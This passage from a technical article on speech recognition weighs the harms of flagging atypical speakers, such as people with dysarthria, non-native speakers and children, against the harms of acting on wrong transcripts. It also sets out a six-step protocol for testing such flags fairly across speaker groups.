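Flagging a speaker can prevent harm, because acting on transcripts like those of the severely dysarthric TORGO speakers could lead to the wrong medicine or payment. Ulmer and colleagues add that without a warning, a model may make many bad predictions before anyone notices a problem with a new group.

Flagging can also deny people a service that works for them. A system that refuses unfamiliar speakers would turn away even TORGO's two speakers with mild dysarthria. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold withholds answers most often from the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect. The matching rule for children's reading has a similar effect on weaker readers.

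Choi and colleagues warn that people may read pronunciation scores as judgements of intelligence or language ability, which would add to the stigma that dysarthric and non-native speakers already face. They also note that focusing on "correct" phonemes can penalise normal variation and distract from whether the person is communicating successfully.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with the flag. In the first telephone scenario, the 47.5 false alarms would each delay a caller by a few seconds if the system reads the transcript back and asks for confirmation, but would deny those callers the service if it ends the call. A flag should normally add a check or offer another way to respond, such as typing or speaking to a person. Refusing to act on speech makes sense only when a mistake would be dangerous and an alternative is available. Speakers who are flagged repeatedly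 should be able to turn off the extra checks if their transcripts are good.

### A test protocol

1. Before looking at the test speakers, decide whether the score should detect a population, an atypical sound or a wrong output. Fix the layer of the speech model and the way of combining phoneme scores at the same time.
2. Use different speakers for fitting, setting the threshold and testing. Hold out at least 19 healthy speakers for a 5% threshold, or 59 for 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%.
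3. Include healthy controls in the test, with enough people from each accent and age group that will use the system. Record everyone with the same equipment, in the same conditions and reading the same material, then check whether the score can separate the groups from the pauses alone.
4. Compare the score with kNN, the log posterior and MaxLogit. Tune every method equally, on speakers who don't appear in the test.
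5. Report false alarms and misses for each group at the chosen threshold, and calculate the share of flags that would be right with the expected mix of users. If the aim is to catch wrong transcripts, measure those directly.
6. Calculate intervals by resampling whole speakers. If a group has no false alarms at all, use an exact binomial limit based on the number of speakers, because resampling would give an interval from zero to zero.
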